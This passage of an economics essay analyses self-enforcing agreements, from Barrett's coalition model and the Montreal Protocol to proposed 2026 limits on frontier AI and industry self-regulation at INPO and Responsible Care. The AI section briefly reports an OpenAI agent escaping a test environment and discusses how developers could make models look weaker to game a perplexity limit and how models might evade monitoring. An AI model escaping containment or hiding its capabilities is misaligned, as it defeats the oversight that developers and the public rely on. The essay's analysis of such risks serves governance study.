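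How long the parties expect the agreement to last also affects whether they keep it today. If it will probably collapse soon, a party that cheats has less to lose. A *q* of 0.1 cuts the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81, and the limit in the example falls from $90 million to about $43 million. The developer that would have run the $50 million test now skips it, only because it doubts the agreement will last.

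In the formula, an agreement ends once it leaves the range, but the parties may renegotiate, as GM and Fisher apparently did in 1922. The formula also keeps *q* constant, but for AI the danger may grow over time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI but keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's example, this response time starts at 12 months and falls to less than six by the end of the second year. As it shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

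Halving the cost of monitoring extends the workable pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. These figures come from an invented scenario, so the exact months mean little. But Gan set out to test a five-year pause proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and in the example even the cheaper monitoring supports only about half that time.

Some rules don't need enforcement because following them benefits the developer in every period. Suppose guarding its model weights costs a developer $5 million a year. Without the guards, it would face an extra 3% chance each year of a theft that would cost it $1 billion, an expected loss of $30 million. Dropping the guards would therefore leave the developer $25 million a year worse off on average. It keeps them even if nobody is watching, no rival would retaliate and the race may end next year.

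How long a rule like this lasts depends mainly on the model's value. If the model became obsolete and its theft would cost only $100 million, the expected loss would be $3 million and the guards would no longer be worth their price to the developer. A pact to delay releases also depends on what rivals do, what they can see and how long everyone expects the race to go on.

### Courts and private sanctions together

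Telser and the 1981 paper on price premiums leave out the courts to study private sanctions on their own, but in practice companies use both courts and private sanctions. Klein argues that the purpose of a written contract is often to supplement a company's limited reputation. A contract can't specify good performance exactly, but if it blocks the most tempting ways to cheat, the threat of lost business can deter the others. Legal terms then widen the self-enforcing range, although the agreement no longer enforces itself in Telser's strict sense.

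The impatient developer in the example, with a *d* of 0.6, would lose an average of $15 million by skipping a test that costs $50 million. With a 50% chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation would raise that average loss to only $15.5 million.

Suppose instead that a court takes back the whole saving whenever a breach is discovered, much as California's attorney general wants OpenAI to give up profits from risky practices. The developer then keeps its saving only half the time, and the limit doubles to $30 million, which is still too low to protect a $50 million test. If whistleblowers and outside testers raised the chance of detection to 0.75 but no court took back the saving, the limit would be $22.5 million. With both changes, it would be $90 million, because a developer that cheated would be more likely to lose its rivals' cooperation and would keep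 its saving only a quarter of the time. Disclosure and liability laws may therefore work far better together than either does alone.

Legal terms can also backfire. Klein blames the breakdown at GM partly on the contract, since Fisher could exploit GM only because a court would have enforced GM's promise to buy. The wording suited conditions in 1919, but in 1925 Fisher used it to defeat the purpose of the deal. A legally binding safety framework could become outdated in the same way if a developer kept running the listed tests long after the developer's models had outgrown them.

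## Agreements among many rivals and the ozone treaty

When two developers make a pact, either can punish cheating by ending the pact. Among ten developers that threat is less believable, because ending the pact would also hurt the nine that kept their word. Economists have studied this problem mainly in environmental treaties, since no world government can force a country to sign a treaty or stay in it.

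### Why large pacts fall apart

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join a treaty that each was free to leave. Under his test, borrowed from the theory of price cartels, a treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. He found that such a treaty can have many members, but mainly when they gain little more from it than from acting alone, and that few countries stay when cooperation would bring large gains.

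A standard example shows why. Suppose each unit of safety effort, such as research that everyone can use, raises the payoff of all *N* parties by 1. Supplying *q* units lowers a party's own payoff by *q*²/2, so each extra unit lowers it by more than the last. A party acting alone supplies 1 unit, because another unit would lower its payoff by more than the 1 it gains. A coalition of *k* parties counts the benefit to all its members, so their combined payoff is highest when each member supplies *k* units. Outsiders still supply 1.

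Each member then gets

*k*² + (*N* − *k*) − *k*²/2

The first two terms are everyone's effort and the last is the member's own cost. If one member leaves, the other *k* − 1 members each cut their effort to *k* − 1, and the leaver gets

(*k* − 1)² + (*N* − *k* + 1) − 1/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives the value of staying:

−(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2

This is 1/2 for a pact of two, zero for a pact of three and negative for anything larger. A stable pact can therefore have no more than three members. This limit doesn't depend on the total number of parties, because *N* no longer appears in the formula.

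If ten parties all cooperate, each supplies 10 units of effort and gets a net benefit of 50. A party that leaves cuts its effort to 1 unit and saves 49.5 in costs. It loses 9 in benefits because its own effort falls, and another 9 because the other nine each supply one unit less. Leaving therefore makes it 31.5 better off.

The nine others could threaten to abandon the pact if anyone left. Everyone would then get only 9.5, so nobody would want to leave. But the nine would get 41.5 each if they continued without the leaver, so they have no reason to carry out the threat. Telser's condition for a self-enforcing agreement is hard to meet here because the punishment hurts those who impose it.

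How much this matters depends on the number of parties:

| Number of parties | Total effort with no pact | Total effort with a pact of three | Total effort if all cooperate | Share of the possible gain that a pact of three achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 100 | 12% |
| 100 | 100 | 106 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

This is mildly good news for AI, which has only a handful of frontier developers. A pact of three out of five would achieve almost half of what is possible. But it would be hard to decide who joins, because with five parties each member gets 6.5 and each outsider 10.5, so every developer would like a pact but would prefer to stay outside it.

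The same example also shows how a treaty can have full membership and no effect. If nobody could supply more than 1 unit, everyone would supply 1 anyway, so all of them could willingly sign a treaty that required it.

The example leaves out competition. Outsiders in it benefit from the members' safety work but don't take the members' customers. An AI developer outside a pact might do both, and so would have more reason to stay out. On the other hand, each party in the example decides only once. Parties that deal with each other for years can sometimes sustain more cooperation, if they are willing to punish those who don't cooperate.

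### Making it costly to stay out

A pact can grow if its members refuse to trade with outsiders. Suppose there are ten parties, and both sides lose 4 when a trading relationship is broken. A pact of two is at a disadvantage, since each member loses eight partners and each outsider loses only two. As the pact grows, members lose fewer partners and outsiders lose more. Once it has six members, a seventh party is indifferent between joining and staying out. The eighth gains 2.5 by joining, and the tenth gains 4.5. When all ten have joined, the ban causes no losses because there are no outsiders.

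The remaining problem is getting from two members to seven. A minimum participation clause solves it by delaying the pact until enough parties have joined, in this case seven, so early signers lose no trade while they wait. Once the pact starts, each of the seven gets 15.5 even after the lost trade, compared with 9.5 without a pact. Each also knows that the pact won't start unless it signs.

### What the Montreal Protocol required and achieved

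The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both devices. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The original treaty required industrial countries to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption could delay these limits by ten years.

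The treaty would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and its export markets.

The members later made the treaty much stricter. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production and set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. In 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. In 2022 the UN's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

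The treaty has also survived at least one serious breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned substance, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the breach without any factory's permission because the gas was in the air, but it still took them several years.

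The science became more alarming, substitutes appeared and money became available in the same few years, so it is hard to say how much each of these and the trade bans contributed to the treaty's success. China and India, for example, joined only after the members had set up the fund. Barrett later gave the treaty's trade clause much of the credit.

### Did DuPont back the treaty to sell substitutes?

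DuPont, an American chemical company, was the largest maker of CFCs, with about a quarter of the world market. It had resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it began to support international limits. *There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, 1997) explains this change as strategy. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. International limits would create a market for more expensive substitutes, and DuPont's research gave it a good chance of leading that market. If this explanation is right, the treaty was an interest-backed rule even for DuPont, which seemed to have the most to lose from it.

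DuPont's preference for an international rule fits this account. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 while European producers kept selling theirs, and another rule that applied only in the United States would have given those producers more business. But a company with no substitutes would also have wanted the same rule to bind its rivals, so DuPont's preference doesn't show that this account is correct.

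The timing fits less well. In 1986 DuPont wanted to limit the growth of CFCs, not to abolish them. In early March 1988 its chairman was still telling US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A company eager to sell substitutes would presumably have asked for deep cuts sooner.

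Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) disputes the idea that industry supported controls because it already had alternatives. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and in 1986 it thought commercial products were about five years away. Its lead was not secure either, since the British company ICI, which had been much less keen on controls, began selling a leading substitute at about the same time as DuPont.

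The most likely explanation is that the prospect of selling substitutes mattered more after 1987 than before. DuPont first accepted limits partly because of pressure in Washington and partly because it feared a rule that would cover only American companies. It then invested heavily in substitutes, so a weaker treaty would have cost it money. The treaty therefore helped create DuPont's financial interest in keeping it. A study that looked only at who favoured a rule when it was adopted would miss this effect.

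### Did the treaty change what countries did?

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, doubt that the treaty caused the early cuts. They studied emissions in the late 1980s, before the required cuts were due. Many countries had already cut more than the treaty demanded, and richer countries tended to cut more, as one would expect if each country cut emissions only as much as it wanted for its own protection. Murdoch and Sandler suggest that the treaty may have been more symbolic than cooperative.

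Estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1988 support them, at least for the United States. The agency estimated that following the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and that the country would gain over $1.3 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. The United States therefore hardly needed a treaty to persuade it to limit ozone-depleting chemicals.

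Timothy Swanson and Robin Mason (2002) find in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* that the treaty reduced countries' use of CFCs, even after accounting for how that use changes as countries get richer.

The two findings can be reconciled. Murdoch and Sandler cover only the first few years, when the countries that cared most about ozone were acting. The harder tests came later, when members had to give up CFCs completely and poorer countries with growing demand had to join. Even the early cuts may not have been fully voluntary, because companies that expected a treaty had a reason to start cutting before it took effect. So the treaty's additional effect was probably small at first and larger later.

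### The proposal for agreed limits on AI

In the autumn of 2026 several AI developers proposed something similar for themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

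None of this set a limit on how capable an AI model may be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits in November. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the main passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone, and more limits would follow.

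On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no developer pass a limit without showing that its safeguards are good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. The two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

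The difference between the accord and the proposal is roughly what one would expect from Barrett's result. Six companies quickly signed up to audits and oversight, which required them to give up relatively little. The limit on capability, which could require them to give up a great deal, is still a proposal.

### Who could detect a breach?

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if those are natural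 logarithms.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, which developers rarely do, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the details.

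The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

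Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that it would be terrible at predicting ordinary text. A limit gives developers, who normally want their models to look as strong as possible, a reason to make them look weak.

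The third drawback Kaplan sees is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, developers could follow the rule and still increase the risk. Anthropic also warns that companies could use the delay to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

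Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and perplexity is usually an average per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does, so its models look closer to any limit. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.4, its loss per token is 1.4 when the word is one token and 0.7 when the word is two, although the model predicts the word equally well. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character on an agreed text, but the other problems are harder to fix.

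The proposal still has some value despite these flaws. Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They conclude that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. A number is harder to dispute than a developer's judgement that its model is safe. Pachocki himself suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan wants to add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

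Scientists could check for breaches of the ozone treaty by sampling the air, but the evidence of a breach in AI is inside the company, so someone has to take measurements there. Amodei proposes that evaluators work inside each developer, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has started doing this voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to let such evaluators check how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

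In an early attempt at outside evaluation, the research organisation METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it means that rivals would have to take an evaluator's word. In the simple formula for two developers, *p* would then depend on whether they trusted the evaluator.

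### What a breach would gain, and for whom

Holding back puts a developer at a disadvantage against its rivals. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its agents escaped from a test environment, and Altman and Brockman say this came "at a real competitive cost". The claim is plausible, although they have an interest in making it because it makes the company look responsible.

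A developer that secretly crossed a limit could gain much more than one that skipped a safety test. Skipping a test saves a fixed amount, but a more capable model brings in customers and helps build the next model. Amodei says AI's growing ability to help build its successors has been the main cause of the faster progress since the summer. A small lead might therefore grow fast enough to end the race before anyone noticed the breach.

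Developers would also disagree about what kind of limit to have. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical response to Amodei's essay, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. If all companies slow down equally, the leader stays in front. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up until they reach it. The company in front should therefore prefer a limit on speed, while the companies behind it should prefer a ceiling. This makes agreement harder, though it doesn't prove that anyone's concern about safety is insincere.

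Safety methods could also give an AI company the kind of advantage that CFC substitutes gave DuPont. Under Altman and Brockman's plan, a developer may exceed a limit once it shows that it has adequate safeguards. If each company could do this separately, the one with the best methods for monitoring AI could sell a stronger model first, which would give it a commercial reason to support the limits and invest in safety research. If all companies had to wait for the same milestone, that advantage would disappear, and each might leave the research to the others.

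### Developers outside the pact

A pact among American companies would leave out Chinese developers, who could use the delay to catch up. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. American companies that expected this would be less willing to join, or would insist on the option to leave. Some of Anthropic's commitments already depend on what its rivals do.

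The nearest equivalent to the ozone treaty's trade ban is the US restriction on selling advanced chips to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes seeking cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping the restrictions in place. Keeping them may slow China down, but it gives China no reason to join a pact. The Montreal Protocol ended the trade ban for any country that joined, so joining had an immediate reward. If China would face the same chip restrictions inside the pact as outside it, it would take on all the burdens of membership without that reward.

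### Whether competition law allows the pact

Unlike the ozone treaty, which was between governments, an agreement between companies has to comply with competition law. Barrett borrowed from the theory of cartels, which are agreements that this law exists to prevent.

US law forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, thinks a court could see a formal pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Companies that lost such a case would owe triple damages.

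Safety may not be a valid defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about AI, where a disaster could hurt millions of people who never bought the product, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

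The safest course legally is for each developer to decide on its own to hold back. Kaplan describes the proposal in nearly these terms, with each company adopting the limits individually. But without a promise from the others, a developer has little assurance that they will hold back too. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove in court that there was an agreement. Separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor would be easier to defend, but not legally safe, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

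Companies can be sued without a written agreement. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accuse the companies of forming an illegal pact, largely by replying favourably in public to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint also cites Amodei's statement that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public statements may be weak evidence of a deal, but the suit gives every developer a reason to say less about its plans, even though its rivals need that information to trust it.

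Critics suspect that the companies want permission to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but wanted government guidance. One said in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Two suggested that the Justice Department issue letters reviewing specific plans in advance. Lawfare published a similar proposal for guidance that would place good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help with shared research and testing more than with a limit on what companies may build.

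A statute would remove most of the legal problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei now wants one that includes limits on the speed of AI progress. A statute would also bind American developers that refused to sign a pact, so they could no longer gain by staying out. Binding developers in China would require an agreement between the United States and the Chinese government.

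## Industries that sought or policed their own regulation

Companies in other industries have asked for laws that bind them, and some have set up their own inspectors, although a statute that limited every American AI developer would look like a burden on the industry. Economists and sociologists have three main explanations for why companies seek or police their own regulation, and these lead to different expectations about whether the rules will make anyone safer.

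### Three accounts of why firms accept regulation

The economist George Stigler argues in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry may want four things from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Cash is less attractive because it draws in new firms that share it, while limits on entry keep the gains for existing firms. When Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

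Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete, or where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Most of this fits Stigler's theory, although officials who only wanted to protect the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads.

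Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, noticed that some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they get the bars' customers. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

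Such a coalition can break up if new technology, changing costs or new information makes the rule less valuable to the companies that profit from it, much as an agreement can leave the range in which it is self-enforcing. AT&T lost interest in its protected telephone monopoly when satellites and computers created better opportunities in markets that the same rules closed to it.

The remaining explanation is shared reputation. If outsiders can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, an accident at one firm hurts them all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study in which one company's drug recall reduced its rivals' share prices by about 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them. Firms in this position have a reason to accept rules that also bind the least careful firm.

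How established firms treat weaker rivals can help distinguish these accounts. If Stigler is right, they will favour rules that drive those rivals out. If they fear for a shared reputation, they will help weaker rivals meet the standard, and their interest in doing so will begin after an accident at another firm's plant. If a coalition of Yandle's kind is at work, the text of the law should give campaigners their main aim and companies the terms that affect their profits.

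Rules with a good safety record can still serve the industry's interests. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman points out that rules on drug testing and bank safety can benefit the public and still favour large firms, which can more easily afford to comply.

### Federal meat inspection

By 1890 several European governments had banned American pork, mainly because of trichinae, parasitic worms that infect people who eat undercooked meat. Meanwhile, refrigerated railway cars let a few Chicago packing companies slaughter cattle centrally and undersell butchers across the United States. The butchers claimed that Chicago beef came from diseased cattle. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (Libecap, 1992) traces the federal inspection law of 1891 to these disputes. Packers and cattle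 raisers wanted a government certificate that buyers would trust.

The Department of Agriculture carried out the inspections, and Germany, Italy and France lifted their bans before the end of the year. Foreign buyers could not tell one packer's pork from another's, so the packers shared a reputation, and the law repaired it. Because taxpayers paid for the inspections, the law was also a subsidy of the kind Stigler describes.

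The pressure for a stricter law in 1906 came from outside the industry. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants, and investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of it. Meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed a bill that would make inspection compulsory, charge packers a fee for each animal and require a date on every can of meat. The packers said they favoured inspection, but they fought the fee and the dates. The final act left out both and instead funded inspection with $3 million a year from the Treasury.

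Gabriel Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) portrays the big packers as supporting regulation because it raised their small competitors' costs. This is only partly convincing, because the act covered meat that crossed state or national borders, so the smallest slaughterhouses, which sold locally, escaped federal standards until 1967. Yandle's account fits better. Reformers got inspectors with the power to condemn meat, and packers got an official stamp at public expense, which Sinclair resented. Packers could have valued inspection and still fought the fee, since a company willing to pay for something would rather get it free.

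The act is still in force 120 years later. Taxpayers still pay for inspection during normal hours, while plants pay for overtime. The act's effect on safety has been less impressive. Inspectors removed visibly diseased carcasses, but they relied on sight, touch and smell, which can't detect bacteria. The department had examined pork for export under microscopes, but it stopped in 1906. Around 1940, autopsy studies found trichinae in about one American in six. In 1993, hamburgers contaminated with *E. coli* killed four children and made more than 700 people ill. Three years later, the department issued a rule requiring plants to test for bacteria.

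### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the shares of other electricity companies fell and regulators demanded changes at plants across the country. By December the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying that each licensed operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from this remark, and he judged INPO a surprising success.

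INPO's inspections work roughly like this:

1. About every two years, INPO sends some 20 people to a plant. Some are its own staff and others are on loan from other operators.
2. For about two weeks the team watches people work, tests control-room crews in a simulator and interviews managers. It compares what it finds with INPO's standards, which go beyond the government's minimum.
3. The team presents the weaknesses to the company's chief executive, and the company must reply with a plan to fix them.
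4. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
5. At a closed annual meeting, the chief executives see how every plant scored.
6. The next team checks whether the company has carried out its plan.

When the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) ranks plants in front of the industry's chief executives, the one whose plant comes last has a strong reason to act. INPO also shares its grades with the operators' insurer, which charges less for better plants. As a last resort, INPO can go to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO had done so twice, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

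Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the operating company's board that top managers were to blame, and those managers soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have become much more persuasive once the government had stopped the plant from earning money.

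Shared insurance also gives operators a reason to care about each other. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what they must pay for harm to the public, and since 1975 it has made them split part of the bill. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* gives the amounts for about 2022:

1. The owner of each site buys $450 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor's owner contributes an equal amount, up to about $131 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this raises up to $12.45 billion.
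3. If that is not enough, each owner may owe up to 5% more, and then Congress decides how to find the rest.

If a reactor accident caused $5 billion of damage, private insurance would cover the first $450 million and operators would have to share the remaining $4.55 billion, or about $48 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe almost $480 million for an accident at another company's plant. Its own good record would not reduce the bill, so it can lower this risk only by helping to make other plants safer.

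Even so, the assessments probably don't explain why the companies founded INPO. In 1979 the maximum was $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise it to $63 million until 1988. A much more serious danger was that the government would close every plant after another accident. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells almost $1 million of electricity a day, so a shutdown of about four and a half months would cost as much revenue as the full assessment of $131 million.

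Shared reputation is the best explanation for why US nuclear utilities policed themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Most of the utilities had local monopolies, so they had little to gain by driving one another out of business, and INPO lent experts to badly run plants. INPO was also cheap, costing about $100 million a year around 2010, or roughly $1 million per reactor.

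More than four decades after its founding, INPO still inspects every American nuclear power plant. The average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. It's hard to know how much of this drop was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period and all the operators joined INPO at once, leaving no plants outside it for comparison. INPO also keeps its grades private, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, consider this a good balance, since INPO shares the lessons about operating procedures more widely.

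INPO's safety goals also mostly suited the companies' finances. A reactor that rarely breaks down produces more electricity to sell, and American reactors' output rose from 56% of their maximum in 1980 to 88% in 2000. Blandford and May's history of nuclear accidents suggests that this motive had limits, because companies more often adopted lessons that made plants efficient, such as standard procedures, than lessons that required immediate spending against an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defences. INPO and the NRC also missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid before workers found the hole in 2002.

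### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. To measure how the disaster changed the effect of accidents on the rest of the chemical industry, Barnett and King tracked other chemical companies' share prices for five days after each of 92 smaller accidents in the United States between 1980 and 2000. An average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it.

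The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself, and no outsider had to check the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and King and Lenox report that it had never expelled a company for this.

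The large, well-known companies that had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation were among the most likely to belong. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also among the most likely to belong, and membership could make them look clean.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They measured a company's improvement by the yearly change in its plants' average score.

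Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where one point is a standard deviation, a typical gap between similar plants. When King and Lenox looked at whether companies changed after joining or leaving, the estimate was also unfavourable to Responsible Care, but too imprecise to rule out chance. They cautiously conclude that membership did not speed up improvement.

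The chemical industry as a whole nearly halved its weighted emissions. Compared with 1987 to 1989, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points at companies outside the Responsible Care programme, but only about 2 points at members. A member could therefore announce large cuts while falling behind non-members, and someone looking only at members would have credited Responsible Care with those cuts.

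Companies choose whether to join the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that if those that join find it unusually hard to cut pollution, simply comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it is. They therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. The programme looked no better under this method. In the version they published in 2013, membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9%.

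Responsible Care's effect on accidents looks better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69.3%. Comparing members with similar non-members instead gives an estimate of only 0.66. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

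It makes sense that the programme would reduce accidents and not pollution, because members had more to gain by following its codes on accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its staff and gets into the news, while routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company.

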